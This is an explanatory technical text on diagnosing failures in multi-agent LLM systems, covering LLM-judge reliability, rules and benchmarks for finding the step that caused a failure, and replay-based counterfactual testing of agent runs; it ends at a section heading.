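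Existing failure categories can also be a poor fit for a new kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams of agents that each keep a private context, and finds that three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of conversation history, have no counterpart in such teams. Other failures occur only in these teams, such as one agent never discovering that another has a useful capability. An evaluator should be able to answer "none of these" so that it doesn't force new errors into old categories.

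### Findings about many runs

Some errors become visible only when a developer compares many runs. Manglik and colleagues present a system of agents that looks for patterns across runs. Its "scouts" read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses, and its "investigators" test each hypothesis against the whole collection and label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. For every finding, the system reports how common the pattern is in a named group of runs and lists the identifiers of traces that show it.

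In one example, agents wrote Python code to answer difficult academic questions. In 94 of the 112 runs with wrong answers, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agents cross-checked their work in 19 runs, but none of the checks caught the mistake because they tested for consistency within the same wrong model. The placebo verifier has much the same weakness because it checks the answer against the paragraphs used to produce it.

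With this format, ordinary code can check that the cited traces exist and that the percentages follow from the counts. Manglik and colleagues also give traces short identifiers, because models often miscopy long random ones, and they saw fewer invented references as a result. However, a model decided whether each of the 94 runs fitted the description, so the count is an inferred record. A reader should open a few of the cited traces before relying on it.

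### Model judges that agree and are wrong

Huang and colleagues had two models label the same six runs and found that they agreed on 91% of 22 answers. Since two judges who guess will sometimes agree by luck, they also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models had a kappa of 0.82, which implies that they would have agreed on about half of the answers by chance. This is a good result, but 22 answers is a small sample. If the answers are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 71% to 99%. The comparison also doesn't show how often either model was right.

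*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges on a much larger scale, with 21 models and about 541,000 judgements. The judges compared pairs of answers from three existing benchmarks that have human or objective labels. On MT-Bench, which measures human preferences, the judge with the highest kappa matched people's choices 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51.

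Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. They estimate chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, and at that rate 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap is probably there because their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Their advice to report kappa still seems right, as long as both figures cover the same items.

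A judge can be consistent and biased at the same time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored 0.992 for repeatability, the highest of any judge tested, but it also tended to favour answers in one position. When given each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in that position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Running such a judge five times and getting the same verdict would show only that its bias is stable.

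The stronger models did much better. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias and a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.31 there and GPT-5.4, from 2026, scored 0.61. But a good result on one benchmark didn't guarantee one on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench. The tests used pairs of short answers, with the models' built-in reasoning turned off, so they are only a rough guide to how well a judge would assess one step of a long trace.

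Similarly, high agreement between two different judges can mean that the second adds no information. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on pass-or-fail questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²) and are right in 94% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree every time but are still right only 80% of the time.

Judges can share errors because they had similar training or because they received the same incomplete evidence. Ten different models given only paragraphs 9, 14 and 22 would probably all approve "none". Using judges from several companies reduces the errors that come from similar training, but not those that come from incomplete evidence.

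Manglik and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge reports that the same model had helped to write, then repeated the judging with GPT-5.4. The two judges ranked the competing systems similarly on all three benchmarks, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, so the results are less likely to come only from Claude's bias towards its own work. But both judges might overrate reports that look thorough, so a better test was to have human experts use the reports to improve an agent. The agent's performance rose by 30.4 percentage points with the new system's reports and by 16.2 with those of the strongest alternative.

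*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) similarly argues that a judge needs separate evidence that it is useful for a particular purpose. One of its studies passed every test on "clones" (cases meant to have no real difference to detect) but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

A developer could test the placebo verifier by taking papers whose placebo is known, removing the paragraphs that name it, and running the program on the edited papers. If the verifier approves "none" as true of these trials as often as it does for trials without a placebo, its approval is not evidence of whether a trial used one.

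### How far to trust the evaluator's explanation

An evaluator model's written explanation is a declared record, like the agent's own account of its reasoning, and it may leave out what determined the verdict. If Qwen 3 8B chose an answer because of its position and then praised the answer's clarity, the bias would not appear in the explanation. Norman and colleagues saved the judges' free-form reasoning along with their verdicts, so it should be possible to check how often that reasoning mentions the order of the answers.

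A separate evaluator can receive the original inputs without the agent's reasoning, which makes it less likely to repeat the agent's mistake. It may also have a correct answer to compare with. Both advantages make its verdict more trustworthy, but they don't make its explanation a more accurate account of how it reached that verdict.

Huang and colleagues report a run in which a team of agents correctly identified the actor Bill McCutcheon despite an error in one worker agent's reasoning. The worker had to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor. Its reasoning described him as a software engineer, but it answered "yes" anyway. An evaluator who saw only the final answer, or only the worker's verdict, would count the run as a success.

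The evidence field is more dependable than the explanation because a reader can check it without knowing how the model reached its verdict. If an evaluator marks call 31 as failed and quotes the sentence about the sugar pill, anyone can open event c31 and find that sentence next to the score of 0.12. The experiments in "When reported reasoning does not match the computation" address whether the sentence led the evaluator to its verdict.

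## Finding the step that caused a failure by reading the trace

An evaluator can mark a call as failed, but a failed run often contains several errors, and a developer needs to know which of them led to the bad result. The decisive step is the one at which the run's failure became inevitable, given a stated rule about later chances to recover. Researchers call the search for this step "failure attribution", but their rules differ.

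### Three rules for choosing the step

- The visible-error rule picks the first step at which the trace shows an error.
- The correction rule picks the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run.
- The recovery rule picks the point where the program missed its last chance to recover.

The visible-error rule is the easiest to apply, because ordinary code can search a trace for error statuses. In the placebo run it picks call 41, whose timeout had nothing to do with the wrong answer. Programs also recover from many visible errors. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which three attempts to execute code failed and the agents still produced a usable, though not necessarily correct, answer.

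Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, give a formal version of the correction rule. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and re-run the rest. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : the run succeeds after a correction at step t }

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) applies the rule only to steps that were wrong. Without that condition, the rule could identify a harmless first step as the cause of the failure just because someone could have replaced it with the full solution.

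Under the correction rule, call 31 is the decisive step in the placebo run only if a better score would have led to a better answer. Paragraph 31 describes a sugar pill without using the word "placebo". The answer call's instructions are to reply "none" if the paragraphs name no placebo, so the model might have replied "none" even with paragraph 31 in its prompt. In that case, correcting call 31 alone wouldn't have prevented the failure, and there might be no decisive step under the rule.

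The recovery rule comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It picks the earliest step at which failure is inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation from there also fails. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier is supposed to catch it two steps later. If the verifier misses it, the verifier's step is decisive, because the run could still have recovered until then. AgentRx, another benchmark, uses a similar rule. According to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), AgentRx looks for the earliest critical failure from which the agent does not recover.

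"Every feasible continuation" is too strict if taken literally, since a model could always guess the right answer at the last moment. In practice, the recovery rule depends on what each component was supposed to do, and two people may disagree about that.

### Can the verifier be responsible?

The placebo verifier received paragraphs 9, 14 and 22, so it had no chance of finding the sugar pill. If the program couldn't fetch more text, the run was lost before the verifier started, and the recovery rule leads back to the scoring. (Chen and colleagues' definition assumes that one component acts at a time. With forty parallel calls, failure became inevitable once call 31 had returned 0.12 and three other paragraphs had scored higher. A literal reader could blame whichever of those calls happened to finish last.)

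But the verifier could have helped without finding the sugar pill if a rejection would have made the program search the other 37 paragraphs. If the verifier's job was to decide whether the answer was true of the trial, it should have replied that it couldn't judge, and approving the answer removed the last chance to recover. If its job was only to decide whether the three paragraphs supported the answer, it did that job correctly, and the fault would lie in the program's design, which isn't a step in the trace.

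If the verifier had received the whole paper, approving "none" would clearly have been a mistake, and the recovery rule would identify that approval as the cause of the failure. The correction rule would still identify call 31, because that error came earlier and a better score would have prevented the failure.

| Verifier's situation | Visible-error rule | Correction rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
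| Three paragraphs, no way to get more | Call 41 | Call 31 | Call 31 |
| Three paragraphs, but a rejection starts a wider search | Call 41 | Call 31 | Verifier |
| Whole paper | Call 41 | Call 31 | Verifier |

The table is based on the assumptions that call 42 would have answered "sugar pill" if paragraph 31 had been in its prompt, and that the verifier was supposed to judge whether the answer was true of the trial. A developer who wants to improve the scoring prompt needs the step identified by the correction rule. Someone who wants to know whether the program's safeguards work would learn more from the recovery rule. An evaluator should therefore report which rule it used along with the step.

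### Who&When

The benchmark Who&When (2025) tests and scores failure attribution. It has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, according to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), and human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that one part of the benchmark has 126 runs, averaging 8.7 steps, from teams of agents that software assembled automatically, and the other has 58 runs, averaging 51.6 steps, from hand-built systems.

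Models attempted the task in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log they judged to contain the error. They scored poorly. Chen and colleagues cite GPT-4o scores of 51% to 54% for identifying the agent responsible and about 13% for identifying the step.

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the placebo run, such a log would show that call 42 returned "none" but not which paragraphs it was given. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, developers couldn't reliably find the decisive step from outputs alone.

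### TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to test the same task with full traces. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed. Of these, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 91 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. Both systems answered questions that required research and tools. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. The benchmark treats SWE-Agent's planning, orchestration and tool use as separate components.

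A small program between the agents and the model copied every request and response. Each step record has a step number, the component's name and identifier, the complete input, the output, and the raw log of any tool call. Each run's metadata includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. A developer can rerun the original system from the supplied environment.

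Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the runs under the recovery rule, then discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. Their agreement before the discussions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa but also works for more than two annotators. Chen and colleagues also say that the annotators divided the runs between them, so it is unclear how many runs these figures cover. The labels are also inferred records, because the annotators relied on reading to judge whether a run could still have recovered.

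The main experiments used GPT-4o and compared four ways of reading a trace. The "agent" in the last row could list the outputs of all steps and then open the full input and output of any step.

| How the model read the trace | Component, answer given | Step, answer given | Component, no answer | Step, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 58.0% | 22.7% |
| By halves | 38.9% | 12.9% | 37.4% | 9.1% |
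| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| With an agent | 65.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% | 26.1% |

"Answer given" means the model also received the task's correct answer or, for software bugs, the test results. The figures usually quoted, 65.9% and 30.3%, come from this easier condition. A developer investigating a complaint may have the correct answer, as the medical reviewer does after finding the sugar pill, but an automatic monitor usually doesn't.

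Reading by halves probably does badly because a single wrong choice rules out the right step. A trace of 30 steps needs about five choices. If each is right two times out of three, all five are right only 13% of the time, which is close to the measured result. Reading step by step fails if the model wrongly flags a step before the right one, because the search ends there. That method had the best step accuracy on Who&When, and Chen and colleagues suggest it did worse on their own traces because they are longer.

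Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. Step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan can look sensible until the agents try to carry it out. An agent that could also re-run suspected steps reached 33.3% overall, a small gain over reading alone.

### What happens without the inputs

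Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record and repeated the test with the agent-based reader.

| Record available | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| No metadata or inputs | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper's headline result is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76% in relative terms, from 0.17 to 0.30. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or roughly 29 more correct answers in 220 runs. Even with the full trace, the reader picks the wrong step 70% of the time.

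Chen and colleagues also conclude that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information than finding the component, citing relative gains in accuracy of 76% for the step and 22% for the component. This conclusion again depends on using relative gains. The absolute gains were almost equal, at 13 percentage points for the step and 12 for the component, and the step's relative gain is larger mainly because its accuracy started lower.

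The experiment still supports keeping inputs. Removing them lowered step accuracy by 11 points, more than a third of the total, while removing the metadata lowered it by 7. For the model that read the whole trace at once, accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.16 when both were removed. OpenTelemetry's default settings therefore produce traces that are much worse for finding the step that caused a failure.

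### Newer scores

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do much better on Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply prompted five recent GPT and Claude models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Step accuracy was 43% to 52% on the short runs and 25% to 39% on the long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, which would mean that the best and worst models there differ by four runs.

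Deng and colleagues report 52.7% accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure and 72.3% in identifying the agent, over all 184 runs. Their method first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces how each suspected error spread. Luo and colleagues re-ran ten existing methods alongside their own, which had the highest step accuracy at 46.7%. The 1,140 runs in LongRCA are much longer, averaging 156 steps, and the highest step accuracy on them was 23.6%. The studies used different models and gave them different information, so small differences between their scores mean little.

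Progress on TraceElephant is harder to judge. Jin and colleagues' trained system reached 35.7% on Captain-Agent's runs and 27.0% on Magentic-One's. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 27.1% over 218 of the runs, compared with 8.7% for picking steps at random. Neither study tried the strongest current models on this benchmark. Jin and colleagues did have GPT-5.6 Luna read whole traces at once, and it scored 14.9% and 8.2% on the two systems. Those scores are well below what Chen and colleagues reported for the much older GPT-4o, so the set-up of the test clearly affects results a great deal.

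Both trained systems scored about 91% on Who&When Pro, but researchers planted the errors in that benchmark. Duan and colleagues' system still found 87% of the planted errors after they masked the content words, so it can't have depended much on the meaning of the steps. Planted errors seem to change the form of the text in ways that natural errors may not.

### Coding agents and runtime faults

Coding agents often leave a failing test, which gives an investigator a place to start. In *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), annotators worked backwards from the failing test to the step that produced the error, then to the earlier decision that led to that step, and so on until they reached a mistake that no earlier mistake had caused. This method resembles the correction rule, except that annotators don't have to decide whether fixing the first mistake would have saved the run. Two annotators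 independently labelled a random 15% of runs, and their kappa for the first mistake was 0.73.

The CodeTracer tool turns a run's files into a tree, separating steps that only inspect the code from steps that change something. A model then searches the tree and returns the stage responsible for the failure, a set of faulty steps, and the evidence. With three models, CodeTracer identified the faulty steps with an F1 score of 46% to 48%, compared with 16% to 19% when the same models read the raw logs. It also used roughly half as many tokens.

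These figures aren't comparable with TraceElephant's 30%, because F1 gives partial credit for a set of steps. If the annotators list four faulty steps and the tool returns four, two of them correct, its F1 is 50% even if it missed the step that caused the failure. The comparison with the raw logs is more informative, and it suggests that organising a trace can help as much as using a better model.

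Some failures begin outside the model. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five applications. The faults included broken tools, slow responses, messages sent to the wrong agent, and guardrails that let through requests they should have blocked. The researchers collected 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones for comparison. The best model at reading the traces, DeepSeek-v4-pro, correctly identified the type of fault in 24.8% of faulty traces, the affected component in 31%, and both in 22%.

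Accuracy varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-v4-pro included the correct fault type among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 traces with a failed tool, but in only one of 25 with a bypassed guardrail. A failed tool leaves an error status, whereas a bypassed guardrail leaves a "pass" that looks like any other. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults, but not with bypassed guardrails.

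In this study, DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 21.6% on identifying the type of fault with complete traces and 24.8% with a one-line summary of each span, even though the complete traces cost over eight times as much to read. This is consistent with TraceElephant's result, because the summaries kept the durations, sizes and error statuses that reveal many runtime faults but not a mistake in reading a paragraph.

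Individual diagnoses were also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, its first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy changed by less than a point. A developer who relies on a single diagnosis may therefore be acting on a chance result.

### Why the component is easier to name than the step

Identifying the step that caused a failure also identifies the component responsible, but the reverse isn't true. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a reader can blame the right agent for the wrong action. The component is also easier to guess because there are fewer to choose from. In the placebo run, a random guess would be right one time in four for the stage and one time in 44 for the step (43 model calls and the sorting code).

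A reader can also work out which component failed from its role. If the program never found the right paragraph, the scoring stage is an obvious suspect even before the reader opens any calls. To identify the step, the reader has to open the calls and notice that 0.12 is a bad score for that paragraph. For this program, knowing the stage would be enough to tell the developer which prompt to change, but call 31 is still useful as a test case for the new prompt.

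Many wrong answers are close to the right step. When Deng and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 read Who&When's logs all at once, it picked the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. It may often have confused a mistake with the message that passed it on. Allowing an error of three steps raises the figure to 68.5%, but this is too generous for short runs because it accepts up to seven steps, which is most of a nine-step log.

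### When experts disagree

The benchmarks above assume that each run has a small set of right answers, usually just one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested this assumption by having three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%.

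Experts sometimes disagree about which step caused a failure because they have different ideas of how the agents should have worked. One expert may expect them to search the web first and count it as an error when they write code instead, while another accepts either approach. In and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underrated models because the benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong.

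This seems partly right. Marking every contributing step leaves more room for disagreement than choosing a single step, so the 16.2% isn't the agreement rate for decisive steps. TraceElephant's alpha of 0.64 is a better guide to agreement on those, and it is well above chance but far from perfect. Ambiguous labels also can't explain why newer models do much better than GPT-4o on Who&When, since the labels stayed the same.

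The disagreement makes 100% accuracy on a single step a doubtful target. One careful annotator could choose call 31 and another the verifier, and both could be right under their own rules. Instead, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and score a model by how well its ranking matches this one.

A short list of suspect steps may be the most practical output for a developer. On the Captain-Agent runs in TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' system ranked the step labelled as the cause of the failure first in 35.7% of cases and among its top five in 78.0%. Those runs average about twenty model calls, so five steps are roughly a quarter of a run. The developer can read those five closely, or correct each one in turn and re-run what follows.

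## Replaying a run to test what made the difference

The trace of the placebo run includes the model's answer to call 42 without paragraph 31 in the prompt, but not the answer it would have given with that paragraph, because nobody has run the call that way.

Researchers often define the decisive step by what would have happened had it been corrected, then ask a model to predict that outcome from the log. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a label based on reading the log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. They want anyone who blames an earlier step to change it, run the rest of the program from there and report the result.

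Replay tests a change by reusing the recorded responses for everything before it. The crudest alternative is to make the change and run the whole program again, but all forty scores might then come out differently, and a better answer might have nothing to do with the change.

### Replay step by step

1. During the original run, a recorder saves every model and tool response, along with the request that produced it.
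2. The recorder computes a hash of each request and files the response under that hash.
3. The developer later runs the program's own code again. Whenever the code makes a request, the replay tool hashes it, finds the recorded response and returns that instead of calling the model.
4. If a request has no match, the tool stops and reports it as the first divergence.

Replaying the placebo run takes no new model calls. The code sends the same forty scoring requests, gets back the same scores, and picks paragraphs 9, 14 and 22 again. If someone has changed a word of the scoring prompt since then, the first scoring request has a new hash and the replay stops there. A tool that skipped ahead to the next matching request would mix the old run with the new one.

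A hash of the request isn't always enough to find the right recorded response. Calls 41 and 42 sent identical requests, but one timed out and the other returned "none". If the store keeps one response per hash, the first attempt gets "none" and the retry disappears from the replay. The replay tool in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks the request's position in the run. Position can be unreliable for parallel calls, because the forty scoring requests may arrive in a different order during replay. A logical step key with an attempt number would handle both cases.

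### Strict and permissive replay

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system for running agents that rebuilds an agent's whole state from its log and can replay the log in two modes. ActiveGraph's hash of a model request covers the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format.

Permissive mode is the default when loading a run. Requests that match the record get the recorded response, and others go to the live model. Strict mode runs the code again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and raises an error at the first difference.

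Suppose the developer rewrites the answer prompt. Permissive replay takes the forty scores from the record and calls the live model only for the answer, so the developer can try the new prompt without repeating the scoring calls. Strict replay stops at the answer call because the request has changed. Strict mode is better for checking that a record can reproduce its run. For example, if the program puts the current time in every prompt, no request will match the record. Permissive replay would then send every request to the live model, and the developer might believe that the scores came from the record.

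Code that reads the clock or draws random numbers behaves differently each time, so ActiveGraph requires such code to take these values from the log. It doesn't enforce the rule in advance, but strict replay catches violations. Nakajima's demonstration, an investigation of three companies, produced 671 events with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs with the same stored responses gave identical logs. This shows that the surrounding code is deterministic, but not how a live model would behave.

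ActiveGraph can also fork a run, which means copying its events up to a chosen point and continuing from there with a change. If the change comes at step 150 of 200, the developer only has to run the steps from 150 onwards.

### When a replay is valid

Luan and colleagues give four conditions for a valid replay:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same as in the original run.
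2. The program's own code always does the same thing when it has the same state, inputs and responses.
3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the program's state.
4. The tool returns a recorded result only after checking the request's position and content, and it checks each rebuilt step against a hash of the original.

It is easy to overlook that a record is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each state and continued. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. Each restored copy had the same hash as the saved state, but the saved state left out the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once they saved that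 position too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

Two obvious checks would have missed this error. Five copies of the same saved state always agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong position. The final results always matched the original because the test script retried each failed tool until it worked. The script didn't use a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much such an error would change an agent's behaviour.

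Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend resuming a run without edits and measuring how often it matches the original. They found no such measurement in the methods they examined for intervening on agents, including Causal Agent Replay and DoVer, both described below.

### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

After the change, the program calls the live model, and the model's answers can vary. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Identical requests often get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the token with the highest score.

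The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the sums. If two tokens have almost the same score, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

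Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by asking a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers forced the additions into an order that didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

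The fix makes servers slower. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs the fixed order can slow the whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%, and suggests this may be why providers rarely offer it. In November, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) proposed reducing the problem through training.

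Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. But a seed doesn't control the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a seed also can't keep a web page or database from changing. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run.

### Restoring paragraph 31

Because of this variation, a developer has to run each version several times and compare success rates. An intervention changes one step and re-runs the steps after it. For the placebo run, the developer can replay the forty recorded scoring calls but change the score of 0.12 to 0.72. The sorting code then picks paragraphs 9, 14 and 31, and the answer call and verifier run live.

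The comparison needs a control, which is the same replay with the score left at 0.12. Suppose 3 of 20 control runs give the right answer, because the model guesses "sugar pill" without any evidence, and 15 of 20 do with paragraph 31 restored. (These counts are invented, and an answer this short would probably vary less at temperature zero.) The success rates are 0.15 and 0.75, so the estimated effect is 0.60. An approximate 95% interval is

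0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20) = 0.60 ± 0.25

or 0.35 to 0.85. The formula is rough for samples this small. A method that combines separate Wilson intervals for the two rates, which work better with few runs, gives 0.30 to 0.77. Both intervals are well above zero, so restoring the paragraph almost certainly helps.

The result supports blaming call 31 under the correction rule. But even with the right paragraph in the prompt, the program still fails in a quarter of the runs, perhaps because the instructions tell the model to reply "none" if the paragraphs name no placebo. The developer should probably change both the scoring and the instructions.

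### Redrawing each decision

In the placebo example, the developer already suspects call 31. The tool in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) can instead search for the responsible step by intervening on each one. It has five kinds of intervention: sample the model's decision again, force a particular decision, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model. After each intervention, the tool continues the agent's run live several times and estimates how often the outcome is bad.

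Redrawing a decision changes only chance, so it shows whether the outcome was still open at that step. But it also redraws every later step. Suppose an agent reads a customer's message, decides to give a refund it shouldn't, and then calls the refund tool. Redrawing the harmless reading step gives the agent another chance to decide correctly, so reading the message appears to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect distinguishable from zero. In this example, that step is the decision, because the agent has already decided by the time it calls the tool. This rule resembles the recovery rule because both identify the last chance to avoid the failure.

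Some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step program that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that each of those steps goes wrong in 30% of redraws, so redrawing both makes the program fail 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Redrawing only one step of a failed run leaves the other mistake in place, and the program then fails 30% of the time. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.70, and the two effects add up to 1.40, which is more than the total.

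The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages how much each mistake adds across every order in which the mistakes could be introduced. Here each mistake adds 0.21 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so each should get 0.455. Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and roughly zero for the harmless step.

These tests show that the arithmetic works when the answer is known, but not how well the tool would work on real agents, whose steps are harder to redraw. Shah's demonstrations also used simulated tools.

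### Testing new code against an old run

Sampling a model's decision again can't reveal a mistake in ordinary code, because the code does the same thing every time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents cut-point replay for this case. The developer marks the points where the program calls a model or tool, or chooses a route. In a replay, any of these steps can run live with new code while the others return their recorded outputs.

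For instance, the developer of the placebo program might wonder whether keeping five paragraphs instead of three would have prevented the error. The developer can replay the forty recorded scores through the new sorting code in almost no time. The replay shows that keeping five wouldn't have helped, because paragraph 31 scored too low to make the top five.

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small incidents. In one, a user wanted to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the agent's tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The cut-point test replayed the model's recorded order and ran the trading tool live. It correctly failed with the original tool and passed after the researchers added a limit on the value of a sale. A test that replayed every output, including the tool's, failed both times because it never ran the new code. All six incidents showed the same pattern.

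The researchers then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as altering a comparison sign, to see whether the tests would catch them. The cut-point tests caught 51, and the tests that replayed everything caught none. Of the other 141 changes, 110 made no difference for the one input in each recording, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 affected details that the tests were designed to ignore, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action.

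The evaluation shows that the mechanism works. It doesn't show how often the mechanism would catch faults in practice, because the models were simulated and the same people wrote the incidents, the fixes and the tests. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce a recorded error such as the timeout in call 41.

### Repair or luck?

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model propose the interventions. It divides a failed run into trials, each starting with a new plan, and a model guesses which step went wrong in each trial. DoVer then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and resumes the run three times. The researchers counted a guess as supported if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but made little or no progress.

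| Tasks | Trials | Successful re-runs | Supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The remaining guesses were partly supported, meaning the agents made progress without solving the task. On a separate set of maths problems, 49% of re-runs succeeded.

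The refuted cases show the value of testing a guess. In one, the model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already done in the original run, and the task still failed. Most inconclusive cases occurred because an agent couldn't carry out the edit. DoVer told one agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three of these cases.

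Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each fix the same failed run. A successful edit therefore shows one way to prevent the failure, but it doesn't prove that the edited step was decisive.

The main results have no control that resumes from the same point without an edit, so some of the successes may be luck. If unedited runs succeed 30% of the time, at least two out of three would succeed by chance in about 22% of cases.

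Luan and colleagues measured how often rerunning a task changes the outcome by chance. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. Restarting from the beginning, with up to three attempts, solved 6.9% of them. One of these tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the weather data, but they based an answer of 30% on general historical patterns, and it happened to be right. The researchers also re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

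Replay reduced this variation but didn't remove it. Restarting reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, while replaying up to the faulty step and continuing live reproduced it 81% of the time. Most cases had only two or three earlier steps to reuse. In cases with nine or more, replay's advantage was about 26 percentage points, compared with 13 overall.

Luan and colleagues also tried a single targeted repair, replaying each run up to a suspicious step and adding an instruction about what seemed wrong there. This solved 20.2% of the failures. A single replay from a random step solved 3.7%, but it included no such instruction, so the difference could come from choosing the right step, from the instruction, or from both.

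### Two faults that hide each other

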